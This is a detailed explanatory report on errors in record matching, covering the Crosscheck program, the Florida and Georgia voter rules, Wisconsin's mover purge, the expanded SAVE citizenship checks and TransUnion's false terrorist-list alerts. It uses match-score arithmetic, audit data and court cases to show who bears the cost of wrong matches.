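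A shared birth date is much stronger evidence when the name is rare. Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues (2023) studied names that appeared exactly twice among 203 million US voter registrations in *Cross-State Strategic Voting*. When the two registrations were in different states and had the same birth year, the day and month also matched in 87.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.28 percent expected by chance. These figures imply that two such records with the same full birth date have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of belonging to different people.

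### The odds before the comparison starts

The match score measures the evidence in two records. How much evidence is enough depends on how likely a match was to begin with, which statisticians call the prior odds. Two files of a million records each form a trillion pairs. If 20,000 people are in both files, a random pair has about a 1 in 50 million chance of being a match. Each point of the match score doubles the odds, so a pair needs about 25.6 points to reach even odds. A pair that scores lower is more likely to belong to two people than one.

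The table applies this to the Johnsons, using the weights from the earlier example.

| How the program scores the Johnsons | Score | Odds once the prior is included |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, average name weights | 37.1 | 3,000 to 1 that they are one man |
| All fields, weights corrected for common names | 18.2 | 165 to 1 that they are two men |
| The same, ignoring the middle initial | 22.5 | 9 to 1 that they are two men |
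| Only first name, surname and birth date, corrected | 24.1 | Nearly 3 to 1 that they are two men |

Counting people makes the last row easier to understand. If three people in 100 are named David and one in 100 has the surname Johnson, each file holds about 300 David Johnsons, which makes 90,000 possible pairs across the two files. At the earlier example's coincidence rates, about 12 of those pairs share a birth date by chance. Only about six David Johnsons are actually in both files, and recording errors would hide one or two of those matches.

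The prior odds also depend on file size. If both files were ten times larger and the same proportion of people appeared in both, a pair would need another 3.3 points to reach even odds. A match threshold that works well for one hospital may therefore be far too low for a national voter file.

### Interstate Crosscheck

The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program matched voters on first name, last name and date of birth. Kansas created it in 2005 to help nearby states find people who had moved without cancelling their old registrations (Lowe, 2019, *Kansas Voter Tracking System Championed By Former SOS Kris Kobach Is ‘Dead’*). The Kansas secretary of state's office ran the program, which at one time held half of all US voter registrations. Kris Kobach, who was secretary of state for several years, promoted it as a way to find and prosecute voter fraud.

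States participating in Crosscheck submitted their voter rolls, and each received a list of its voters who matched someone registered in another state. Goel and colleagues obtained the lists sent to Iowa. These lists also gave middle names, suffixes, addresses, registration dates and, where known, whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agreed. A pair could appear even if all of these details conflicted. In 2012, Crosscheck handled more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million. Iowa received 100,140 pairs.

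Scott Moore, a Kansas voter, shared a name and birth date with a man in Naples, Florida. Crosscheck matched the two men, and Kobach's office sent Moore's details to Florida in unencrypted emails, according to *Moore v. Schwab* (2018), the ACLU of Kansas' page about the lawsuit it brought for Moore and two others. Florida later released partial Social Security numbers for nearly 1,000 Kansas voters, SC Magazine reported in *Florida makes info on 1K Kansas voters public*.

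Crosscheck ended because of security problems, not wrong matches. It stopped running in 2017, and KMAN (2019) reported that Kobach's office had chosen not to make $20,000 of security upgrades. In December 2019, Kansas settled the lawsuit by agreeing not to restart the program without better security. The ACLU's legal director told Lowe that the program as people had known it was dead. The settlement terms the ACLU lists cover encryption and careless disclosure, but not the matching rule.

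### How many people voted twice?

Crosscheck's supporters were especially concerned about double voting. Two vote records with the same name and birth date might come from one person who voted twice or from two people who each voted once.

In a 2008 paper, *Seeing Double Voting*, Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt tried to distinguish people who voted twice from different voters who shared a name and birth date. As Goel and colleagues describe it, they found 884 pairs of matching records in New Jersey's 2004 election and used a simulation to estimate how many would arise by coincidence. They concluded that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice. But their simulation spread birthdays evenly over each year and ignored changes in the popularity of first names. Both simplifications make coincidences look rarer than they are, so the method counts some namesakes as double voters.

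Goel and colleagues applied a more careful version to the whole country. They started with 126 million records of votes cast in 2012 from the data vendor TargetSmart. They dropped people listed as born on the first of a month and the seven states with suspicious households, which left 104 million records. These contained 763,133 pairs with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

They then took each group of voters who shared a first name, last name and birth year, and estimated the number of double votes in it as

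(m − q × n(n − 1)/2) ÷ (1 − q)

Here n is the number of vote records in the group, m is the number of pairs with the same birthday, and q is the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday. For example, 100 people with the same name and birth year form 4,950 pairs. If q is 1/365, about 13.6 pairs will share a birthday by chance. If the file contains 15 such pairs, the estimate is about 1.4 double votes. To estimate q, Goel and colleagues combined the pattern of birthdays for each first name with the pattern for days of the week. For rare first names, they relied mostly on the pattern for all voters.

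This calculation gave a total of 21,724 double votes across all groups, so about 97 percent of the matching pairs were coincidences. McDonald and Levitt's method would have given about 200,000 for the same records. Goel and colleagues then scaled up their total to include the records they had dropped, and estimated 33,346 double votes among 129 million voters, or about one for every 4,000.

Even that estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every vote record is right. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. About 1.6 million voters in the sample had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3 percent of those second registrations as having voted, that would create about 20,800 false double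 votes, nearly the whole estimate.

Nobody knows the national error rate. Goel and colleagues estimated it roughly by comparing Philadelphia's poll books from the 2010 election with its electronic records in 47 randomly chosen precincts. Of the registrations with no vote in the poll book, 1 percent had an electronic record of voting. At that rate, the national estimate would drop to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000. But one city's error rate may not match the country's, and mistakes in the poll book, such as the one that affected Jeter, would not show up in the comparison.

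The Iowa lists could be used to check the model separately, because two strangers have the same last four Social Security digits only one time in 10,000. In 2012, Iowa's list had 1,483 pairs in which both registrations had a recorded vote and both sets of digits were known. The digits matched in only seven of these pairs, or 0.5 percent. The birthday model had predicted 0.6 percent for Iowa and the other Crosscheck states.

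But most of the matches on Iowa's list were correct if the question was only whether one person had registered twice. Among all the 2012 pairs with known digits, whether or not anyone had voted, 25,987 out of 34,900 had the same digits, a precision of about 74 percent. The figure for 2014 was 70 percent. The results are so different because people who move usually vote in only one place, so looking only at pairs with two votes removes nearly all the true matches and leaves the coincidences.

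The ACLU of Kansas cites outside analyses that found Crosscheck's criteria wrong more than 99 percent of the time. That figure is about right for accusations of double voting. For duplicate registrations in Iowa, the criteria were wrong between a quarter and a third of the time, so an office planning to cancel registrations would still match many of the wrong people.

### Cancelling the right person's wrong registration

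Goel and colleagues also estimated that canceling the registration with the earlier date in each matched pair would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Crosscheck's guide for participating states recommended this when the Social Security digits matched and the middle names were consistent, and Indiana wrote much of it into law.

The estimate comes from the 25,987 pairs of Iowa registrations with matching digits, so in nearly all of them both registrations belonged to the same person. In 2,542 pairs, the person had voted only with the earlier registration, while in seven, both registrations had a recorded vote. That is 363 votes put at risk for each double vote prevented. These votes are at risk because the office wrongly assumes that the older registration is out of date, and almost never because it has matched the wrong person.

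A voter might register in Iowa, move away and register elsewhere, then return and have the original Iowa registration reactivated with its old date. In the date field, some states give the date the person first registered, while others give the date the record last changed.

If an office ignored the digits and applied the rule to every pair that shared a name and birth date, it would make both kinds of mistake. Judging by the Iowa counts for 2012, this would put about 800 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented, even counting only pairs with known digits.

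These ratios are unstable because the number of double votes is small. The 2014 Iowa list had nine double votes, for a ratio of 224 to 1. Dahl and colleagues' data imply a much lower ratio. They identified 590,991 people registered in two states by matching cell phone numbers as well as names and birth dates. In the 2020 election, 15 percent of these people voted in the state where they had registered first, including about 1 percent who had a recorded vote in both states. Cancelling the earlier registrations would therefore have put about 14 votes at risk for each double vote.

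Dahl and colleagues think the 1 percent is probably too high because of recording errors, so the true ratio may be higher than 14. Some of the votes at risk may also not have been legitimate, since some people may have voted in a state that was no longer their legal home. The 300-to-1 figure is reasonable for Iowa's 2012 list, but the data do not support applying it nationally. In both datasets, the rule would interfere with many more single votes than double votes.

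### The case for Crosscheck

Crosscheck's defenders could point to the partial Social Security numbers, which are very good at exposing coincidental matches. In 2012, the digits differed in 8,913 of the 34,900 Iowa pairs where they were known, which suggests those pairs were different people. Only about one more pair of different people would have had matching digits by chance. In the Johnson example, matching digits would add about 13 points, turning odds of nearly 3 to 1 against a match into more than 3,000 to 1 in favour.

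But 65 percent of Iowa's pairs lacked the digits for at least one of the two registrations. If the error rate was the same among those pairs, more than 16,000 of them joined two different people, and the digits could not show which ones.

Defenders also said that a match was only a lead. SC Magazine quotes Kobach calling it "the first piece of evidence that a person may have voted twice". Crosscheck's guide, quoted by the civil rights group Advancement Project (2017), warned that a "significant number of apparent double votes are false positives" and blamed many of them on poll-book errors. This defence is sound if someone investigates each lead before acting on it.

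Before Indiana's Act 442, an approved match led to a letter and a long wait instead of immediate cancellation of the voter's registration. The state sent counties only the matches that agreed on extra details, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson et al* (2018), some counties approved every match they received. The state's computer system did not show officials which registration was newer, and some assumed it was always the one in the other state. Others cancelled registrations when the name was unusual but not when it was common, which is a rough version of the adjustment for name frequency that Crosscheck lacked.

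Indiana told the court that a voter removed by mistake could still vote through an alternative procedure. The court blocked the act anyway and found that the extra matching criteria did not make up for the missing notice and waiting period.

New Hampshire made a similar mistake in 2017. The secretary of state's office suggested that local officials could remove voters flagged by Crosscheck without notifying them first, then had to backtrack, according to NHPR's *State Sends Mixed Signals to N.H. Towns on Rules for Removing Voters* (2017).

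Some people do vote twice, and matching can help find them. In *The Double Voting Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, von Spakovsky and Blair (2020) argue that more states should share their voter rolls through Crosscheck or a similar program, the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC). They cite nine Iowans referred to prosecutors and 18 cases referred in Ohio. But both states found those cases through ERIC, which compares more than names and birth dates. The cases are a good argument for sharing data between states, but they don't show that Crosscheck's simpler rule was reliable.

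### Did Crosscheck flag minority voters more often?

Mother Jones' *Kobach's Voter Fraud Detection Program Is So Flawed* (2017) states that minorities were at particularly high risk of a wrong match because they are more likely to share common last names. This inference from surnames is plausible but calls for caution, because White voters had more false matches than Hispanic or Asian voters in one scenario of the North Carolina simulation.

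Truthout's *Kansas Kills Kris Kobach’s National Voter Purge System* describes the victims as mostly voters of colour. That is weak evidence about matching errors, because a purge list contains both people who have moved and people the program confused with someone else. Renters and younger people move more often, so a group with more of them could be overrepresented on the list even if the program never made a false match.

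Reliably measuring racial disparities in Crosscheck's errors would require knowing each flagged voter's race and which matches were wrong, then comparing false matches per registered voter in each group. The Iowa data can be used to identify wrong matches for about a third of the pairs, but Goel and colleagues do not break the results down by race. Their figures show that Crosscheck confused many people with others who had the same name, but not how unequally those errors affected racial groups.

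## What have audits of voter-roll matching found?

Goel and colleagues could separate Crosscheck's correct matches from its false ones because Iowa's lists recorded whether partial Social Security numbers agreed. Most voter-roll programs provide no such record, so outsiders learn about them from subpoenas, newspaper investigations, poll books and election offices that followed up on the voters they had flagged.

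The systems in this section were ordinary linkage programs and database searches, not AI agents. Officials or fixed rules determined what was done with the results.

Election offices have to clean their voter lists. In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) note that about 10 percent of Americans move each year, often without telling the election office, and that up to one registration in eight may no longer be valid. In *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025) describe a public debate in which some groups equate removals with disenfranchisement and others call the lists "dirty".

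### Florida's felon lists of 2000 and 2004

Florida barred people with felony convictions from voting even after they had served their sentences, unless they had regained their rights. In Miami's 1997 mayoral election, some felons voted anyway, and somebody cast ballots in the names of the dead. The state then hired a data company, DBT Online, to look for felons and other ineligible people on its voter roll.

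DBT urged the state to search only for voters whose names exactly matched a felon's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls*. Florida officials told it to include similar names and accepted an 80 percent match. The World Socialist Web Site (2001) quotes Clayton Roberts, who headed the state's election division, as telling the Washington Post that the state had chosen "not to be terribly strict on the name". If 80 percent meant edit similarity between surnames, Johnson would match Johnston (0.88), and Anderson would match Andersen.

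A loose matching rule can be reasonable if somebody checks each name before acting on it. In Florida, voters had to do much of that checking themselves. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* (2001) describes the purge as working on a premise of "guilty until proven innocent", in which eligible voters had to justify staying on the roll.

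Two of the largest errors came from misjudging who was eligible to vote, not from confusing people with similar names. One list sent to Florida officials included 8,000 people who had committed misdemeanours in Texas, not felonies. Another included at least 2,000 felons who had moved to Florida from states that restore voting rights automatically. A program could link all of these people to the right criminal records and still put eligible voters on the purge list, so DBT's exact-name rule would not have helped them.

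The commission, which had subpoena power, heard 100 witnesses and reviewed more than 118,000 pages of documents. It found that denials of the vote in Florida fell most heavily on people of colour. That finding covers the whole election, including voters whom poll workers turned away for other reasons, so it isn't an error rate for the felon list. There is still good reason to expect a racial gap in the list's false matches, because people who share a surname are more likely than average to share an ethnic background. When a list names many Black people, their namesakes on the voter roll will disproportionately be Black too.

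For the 2004 election, Florida prepared a new felon list with help from the consulting company Accenture. The matching rule was stricter than before in one respect, because it left off voters who shared a felon's name and birth date but had a different race on file, according to an article reposted by the campaign group VotersUnite.

Requiring race to match can protect against false matches, but it works only if both databases classify people in the same way. If a man registers to vote as Hispanic but his criminal record lists him as white, the program treats him as two people, even if everything else agrees. The Sun Journal (2004) reported that the list missed most felons who classified themselves as Hispanic. The list also included people, many of them Black Democrats, whose voting rights the state had already restored.

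The Fellegi-Sunter model would have handled the race field better. Its penalty for disagreement depends on how often one person's two records disagree. If the databases classify Hispanic people differently nine times out of ten, one man's records disagree on race about as often as two strangers' records do, so disagreement should subtract almost nothing from the match score. Florida's rule in effect made the penalty infinite. As a result, the program rarely matched Hispanic voters, which gave them some protection from false matches that Black voters did not have.

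The state scrapped the list in July 2004, after journalists found the flaw. According to the article that VotersUnite reposted, the Commission on Civil Rights asked who had failed to catch it, and a partner at Accenture could not say but denied that it had been Accenture's job.

### Georgia's "exact match" rule

In Florida a match could lead to someone losing their registration, whereas in Georgia a new voter needed a match to register. The review article *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains that Georgia's "exact match" law required the details on a registration form to agree exactly with records from the Department of Driver Services or the Social Security Administration. A typing error, a different spelling of the same name or an outdated record could put the application on hold. Georgia changed the law slightly in 2019.

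The harm from such a rule comes from missed matches. If Georgia's rule missed 9.5 percent of true matches, as Karr and colleagues' exact-match rule did in hospital records, 9,500 of every 100,000 genuine applicants would fail to match. Georgia's actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how carefully its clerks and those at the two agencies typed.

A failed match is also poor evidence that anything is wrong with a registration. Nearly everyone who fills in a registration form is a real person giving their own details, so nearly everyone the rule blocks will be eligible.

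The review article cites work by Enamorado showing that the law could predominantly affect non-white voters. This fits what the North Carolina data showed about compound surnames and inconsistent records. But Enamorado's result is a projection of who is likely to fail the test, which is weaker evidence than a count of eligible people whose applications stalled.

Florida chose a loose matching rule and Georgia a strict one, and each choice put the burden of the state's errors on the voter. Swapping the rules would have protected many of Florida's voters and let most of Georgia's applicants through.

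### Wisconsin's suspected movers

The best audit of a voter-roll program comes from Wisconsin, and it was possible only because the state made an unusual correction after a bad start.

In October 2017, ERIC, the data-sharing organisation that many states use instead of Crosscheck, sent Wisconsin the names of 341,855 voters who might have moved. ERIC had compared Wisconsin's voter roll with the state's motor-vehicle records, other member states' registration and motor-vehicle records, and the Postal Service's register of address changes, which does not include birth dates. Wisconsin mailed a postcard to each voter's registered address. Only 6,153 people replied to confirm that they still lived there, and the state initially removed the other 335,702 from the roll. The National Voter Registration Act prevents most states from removing voters this quickly, but Wisconsin is exempt because it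 has long let people register on Election Day.

Some of the removed voters turned up at the February 2018 primary. Wisconsin reactivated 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data. It listed most of the others in separate "movers" poll books for the April, August and November elections. Those who still lived at the old address could sign the book and vote.

Huber and colleagues used these books to check ERIC's work. ERIC forbids its members to disclose its lists, and Wisconsin refused a request for them, but state law makes poll books public. The team collected the movers books for a random sample of precincts and looked up the 60,145 people listed there in copies of the statewide voter file from before and after the elections. They found that 15,340 had voted from a new address, while 1,695 had voted at the address ERIC had flagged as out of date.

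Scaled up to the whole state, that comes to about 9,000 people, or 3.5 percent of those in the movers books. Huber and colleagues estimated that another 730 or so voters had re-registered at the same address under a new number, which raises the share to about 4 percent.

This figure is a minimum, because the method can't detect people who hadn't moved but didn't vote in 2018. Among suspected movers who did vote, about 9 percent used the flagged address. Huber and colleagues consider that a likely upper bound, since votes at an old address are easier to trace than votes at a new one. The true rate for people in the books is probably between the two figures.

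The postcard did very little to catch the mistakes. Adding up the published figures gives the following count of people who apparently had not moved:

| How the error came to light | Registrations |
|---|---|
| Voter returned the postcard | 6,153 |
| State reactivated the registration over doubtful data | 12,133 |
| Voted at the flagged address (estimate) | 9,015 |
| Re-registered and voted at the flagged address (estimate) | 730 |
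| Total | about 28,000 |

At least 8 percent of ERIC's original flags were probably wrong, and the postcard caught only about 22 percent of these known errors. It caught an even smaller share of all errors, because the known errors leave out people who stayed at their address, ignored the postcard and didn't vote.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a failure to reply suggests a move. If at least 78 percent of people who have not moved fail to reply, and so does everyone who has moved, then a failure to reply multiplies the odds of a move by at most 1.28. On the scale used for match scores, that is less than 0.4 points, a tenth of the effect of the Johnsons' different middle initials. Wisconsin nevertheless treated a failure to reply as enough to remove a voter. Huber and colleagues point out that 83,743 of the cards came back as undeliverable, which is better evidence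 of a move than an unanswered card, and suggest treating the two groups differently.

#### Who had not moved?

Errors were more common for minority voters than for white voters. Huber and colleagues estimated each voter's probability of belonging to each racial group and found that about 2.7 percent of white voters in the movers books had voted at the flagged address, compared with 6.5 percent of minority voters. In a finer breakdown, the rates were about 2.8 percent for white voters, 8.1 percent for Black voters and 5.5 percent for Hispanic voters. The rate for Asian voters did not differ significantly from the rate for white voters.

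The gap remained when the team looked only at suspected movers who had voted under their original registration. The team's method only detects people who vote, so different turnout could have produced such a gap in the full group. Among those who had voted, about 10 percent of white voters had used the flagged address, compared with more than 21 percent of Black voters and more than 17 percent of Hispanic voters. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third, so part of it is due to where people live.

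These percentages are shares of the people flagged, so they don't show whether one group is flagged more often than another. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* found that voters in non-white and low-income zip codes were more likely to be on a later Wisconsin list, and more likely to be on it by mistake. These effects multiply, so if one group is flagged 1.5 times as often as another and its flags are wrong 2.4 times as often, its members are 3.6 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

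Accounting for multi-unit buildings and shared households barely changed the racial gap, although Huber and colleagues had expected complicated addresses to explain much of it. Two agencies may write the same flat number differently, and the program may confuse a son who left a large household with a father who stayed. But people in multi-unit buildings were slightly less likely to be wrongly flagged, perhaps because the state had already reactivated many of them. People who lived with other registered voters were also less likely to be wrongly flagged.

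The main remaining explanation is frequent moves. Someone who moves out, gets a licence at the new address and then moves back will seem to have left for good. Wisconsin's staff also found voters who had registered a car at a business, a holiday home or a child's college address. In all these cases the program links the right person's records but picks the wrong address as the current one. Huber and colleagues could not see how often each voter had moved, so this is still a hypothesis.

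The researchers do not want their results used as an argument against ERIC. Most of the people it flagged had moved, and they doubt that any method of list maintenance could avoid all wrongful removals.

### How SAVE became a tool for checking voter rolls

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) began in 1987 as a way for benefits agencies to check whether an applicant's immigration status made them eligible. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. According to the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026), SAVE queries other federal databases and is not a database itself. Its answers are generally accurate but can be wrong when those databases are wrong or out of date.

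Election offices rarely used SAVE before 2025, and it was badly suited to their work. According to Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, each query cost money, covered one person and required an immigration identification number, which election offices seldom have. SAVE also could not return information on citizens born in the United States. The Brennan Center explains that if the first automated search identified someone as a noncitizen, or couldn't verify an immigrant's citizenship, the agreement with USCIS required the election office to request a second, manual search.

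SAVE had been a way to look up individual immigrants applying for benefits. In 2025, USCIS dropped the fees, let states upload thousands of records at once, and connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department data. States could now check an entire voter roll, and could search with a full Social Security number or just its last four digits.

By September 2026, the expanded system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to a government filing described in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

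### How many of the flagged voters were citizens?

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of the expanded system in December 2026. It found that SAVE had flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and that 22 percent of those flagged were citizens, according to *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026). The 22 percent figure comes from four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data. The center thinks the true share is "likely higher", probably in part because an office learns of its mistake only if the voter replies or someone finds proof of citizenship. A citizen who ignores the letter, as most people in Wisconsin ignored the postcard, still looks like a possible noncitizen.

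Texas had similar results, with more than a fifth of the people flagged there turning out to be citizens.

The 22 percent is the minimum share of flagged voters who are citizens, not a share of all voters checked. Together, the center's two figures mean that for every million voters checked, SAVE flags about 180, of whom at least 40 are citizens and at most 140 are not. The subheading of Nissenbaum (2026), *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, states that SAVE improperly flags at least one in five voters. That would be 13 million of the 65 million people checked, but the article's text reports that the study found hundreds of wrongly flagged Americans.

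SAVE wrongly flags only about one voter in 25,000, yet at least one in five of its flags is wrong. Both figures are true because so few people on voter rolls are noncitizens. The second figure is more relevant to a voter who has received a letter questioning their citizenship.

Precision will also vary from state to state, even if SAVE works equally well in all of them. Friedman and Orey describe an audit in which Utah used SAVE to check more than 2 million voter records in April 2026. It found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. If SAVE had wrongly flagged one voter in 25,000 there as well, it would have flagged about 80 citizens, more than the 52 actual and likely noncitizens. Utah's error rate may have been lower, since the state may have relatively few naturalised citizens for SAVE to get wrong.

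The center's flag rate is well below the one implied by the government's own total:

| Source | Voters checked | Result | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government filing, 26 states | more than 65 million | 28,635 flagged | about 440 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | millions | 0.018 percent flagged | 180 |
| Utah audit | more than 2 million | 52 noncitizens or likely noncitizens | about 26 |

Several differences could explain the gap. The government's total covers many more places, and a state with many immigrants should have more noncitizens on its roll by mistake and more naturalised citizens with outdated records. The counts may also come from different stages of the process. A total of first responses will be higher than one taken after USCIS or a state has removed the obvious mistakes, and Utah's figure comes from the end of an audit. The denominators could differ too, since USCIS has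 reported "queries", and a state that uploads its roll twice makes two queries for each voter. The available figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

For the same reasons, applying the 22 percent to the national total would be risky. The result, about 6,300 citizens among the 28,635 people flagged, is only a reasonable guess at the scale of the problem.

### Outdated records or the wrong person?

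The errors USCIS describes as its most common involve missing or outdated citizenship records, not mistaken identity (The Washington Times, 2026). In one, a person was born abroad as a US citizen but never obtained an official record of their citizenship. In the other, a child arrived as a lawful permanent resident and later became a citizen automatically through a parent, but nobody updated the file, so government databases may still list the person as a green card holder. The second is a clear example of a stale attribute. The first is closely related, except that the citizenship was missing from the record from the start.

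USCIS's ranking gives no percentages, so it can't be used to determine what share of the 22 percent is due to false matches. But a rough calculation suggests the share is small, at least when states supply accurate details. Goel and colleagues' 104 million vote records contained about 740,000 pairs of different people with the same name and birth date. Only one such pair in 10,000 should also share the last four Social Security digits, which leaves about 74. Federal files are larger, so searching them might produce several hundred coincidental matches. Even then, SAVE would wrongly flag a voter only if it used the other person's record and that person was listed as a noncitizen. Mistyped numbers or a loose name comparison would add more errors, but this calculation doesn't estimate how many.

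If that is right, states would gain little from a stricter match threshold, and wrongful flags fall mostly on citizens born abroad, because citizens born in the United States have no immigration file to go out of date. If foreign-born citizens make up a tenth of voters and account for nearly all the errors, their risk of a wrongful flag is about ten times the average, or one in 2,500. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting from a Supreme Court order on SAVE, raised the same concern about recently naturalised citizens losing their registration or having to prove their citizenship before voting.

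USCIS recently lowered the accuracy rate it claims for SAVE from 99 to 98 percent. That rate applies only to the manual checks that USCIS carries out after SAVE has flagged somebody who claims to be a citizen. It doesn't cover the automated answer that a state receives first, which is why the rate can be 98 percent even though 22 percent of the people SAVE flags are citizens.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, raised a related objection when the federal housing department relied on a 1 percent error rate for SAVE, arguing that the figure had no bearing on how well SAVE verifies citizenship (EPIC, 2026). It also cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that USCIS lacked adequate controls to make sure agencies completed the additional verification. People whose cases never get that second check do not benefit from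 its 98 percent success rate.

### The case for SAVE, and the court fight over it

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole judge of whether someone is a citizen but is valuable as a first screen, and it did not recommend abandoning the system. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters, while the few it flags need careful vetting with other information. This seems right, because an office checking a million voters can set aside all but about 180 of them, few enough to investigate one by one.

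The same numbers show that SAVE has not uncovered noncitizen voters on a large scale or led to mass removals, which undercuts some of the larger claims on both sides. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expects little effect on how elections are run and thinks SAVE's return might slightly improve the voter rolls.

In a separate report, the center suggested an alternative to SAVE, a Social Security Administration system that has verified new voters' details since 2004. The system doesn't currently check citizenship, so Congress would have to change it. The center thinks the system could be more accurate than SAVE, but it would still need up-to-date citizenship records.

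The lawsuit against SAVE was mainly about privacy. In June 2026, US District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded version, finding that the way it pooled and disclosed sensitive data violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. An appeals panel voted 2–1 to leave the order in place. The government then went to the Supreme Court, arguing that the order made it harder to detect ineligible voters and undermined public confidence in elections.

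On 25 September, the Supreme Court let the expanded system resume while the case continues, with its three liberal justices dissenting. The election was 39 days away, and federal law bars states from "systematically" removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, though they may still make decisions about individual voters. The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order was preventing the government from helping states with inquiries about individual voters.

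The Trump administration and Republican state officials go further and argue that the 90-day limit should not apply to noncitizens at all, because they were never properly registered. But a state does not know which flagged voters are noncitizens until it has checked. If the center's figures hold, exempting every flagged voter from the limit would remove its protection from at least one citizen for every four noncitizens.

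Systematic removals may become harder to distinguish from individual ones. A county clerk who investigates one voter, requests documents and weighs the reply is clearly making an individual decision, but it is less clear that a clerk who receives 300 names from a bulk upload and cancels them one at a time is making individual decisions, even if each cancellation has its own form.

Election experts expected the Supreme Court's order to have little immediate effect on the midterms, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

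### What carries over to matching agents

An AI agent might compare names better than Florida's 80 percent rule or Georgia's exact-match rule, but even a perfect comparison would leave many of the errors in these cases. With the Texas misdemeanours, the restored voting rights, the Wisconsin drivers' addresses and the unrecorded citizenships, the databases held wrong or misleading information about the right person, and an agent that queries the same databases will receive the same information. Unlike a bulk upload to SAVE, the agent could then look for a naturalisation certificate or a recent lease. Whether that helps depends on the agent recognising that a perfect match on name, birth date and Social Security number does not show that the citizenship field is current.

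Speed is the other concern. Florida scrapped its 2004 list because reporters found the flaw before the election, and Wisconsin learned of its mistake at a low-profile primary, nine months before the November vote. If an agent matches a voter and cancels the registration on the same afternoon, people won't have that much time to find an error.

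## What harm do wrong matches do in credit, housing and welfare?

Wisconsin voters removed by mistake could at least register again on Election Day, but people who lose a loan, a flat or a food ration because of a wrong match often have no quick fix. They may not learn why they were refused, and the company that made the match may not be the one that turned them down.

### The US duty of accuracy

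The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers US companies that collect information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, landlords and employers. It requires these companies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". They must also show people their full file on request, along with a summary of their rights.

The act requires companies to use reasonable procedures, so a single wrong report does not prove that a company broke the law. If the violation is wilful, the person affected can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving how much money they lost, and a jury can add punitive damages.

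### TransUnion's terrorist-list alerts

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife chose a car and agreed on a price at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership then ran a credit check. Ramirez's report came from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit agencies, and carried an alert that his name matched one on a sanctions list. The list, kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), includes terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, according to the US Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). His wife had to buy it in her own name.

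TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. For other records, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, the company required at least one more detail to match, such as an address or birth date. The report named the two listed men Ramirez supposedly matched, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. It also gave Ramirez's middle initial, L, and birth year, 1976, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion* (2020). Anyone who read the whole report could see that the match was doubtful, but the salesman refused to check further.

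TransUnion already knew about the problem from a 2005 lawsuit by Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944, whom it had matched with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. Under the hospital weights used for the Johnsons, the different months and years of birth would subtract 7.3 points, making a match about 160 times less likely. The jury found for Cortez and added a note to its verdict form urging TransUnion to completely revamp its business practices. TransUnion argued that the accuracy duty didn't apply because an outside company, Accuity, stored the list and supplied the software, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2010 and upheld the verdict.

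TransUnion changed the word "match" to "potential match" and required names to agree exactly, so that "Cortez" no longer matched "Cortes", but it still did not compare birth dates. The Ninth Circuit reports that the changes cut the "false-positive rate" from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If that rate is a share of all consumers screened, every million checks still produced about 5,000 false alerts.

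TransUnion could not show that any of the alerts it had sold was correct, so their precision may have been zero even though the rate was only 0.5 percent.

#### How people found out

Some people learned of the alert from a business that had bought their report. Others had to ask TransUnion, which made this difficult. When Ramirez requested his file, TransUnion sent him a copy that left out the alert. The next day it sent a separate letter that said his name was a "potential match" but did not explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company.

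Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011. The count includes only people who requested their file in those seven months, so it omits others whom TransUnion wrongly flagged. The company had sold the alerts since 2002, and many people with an alert had probably never asked to see their file.

#### Why most of them could not sue

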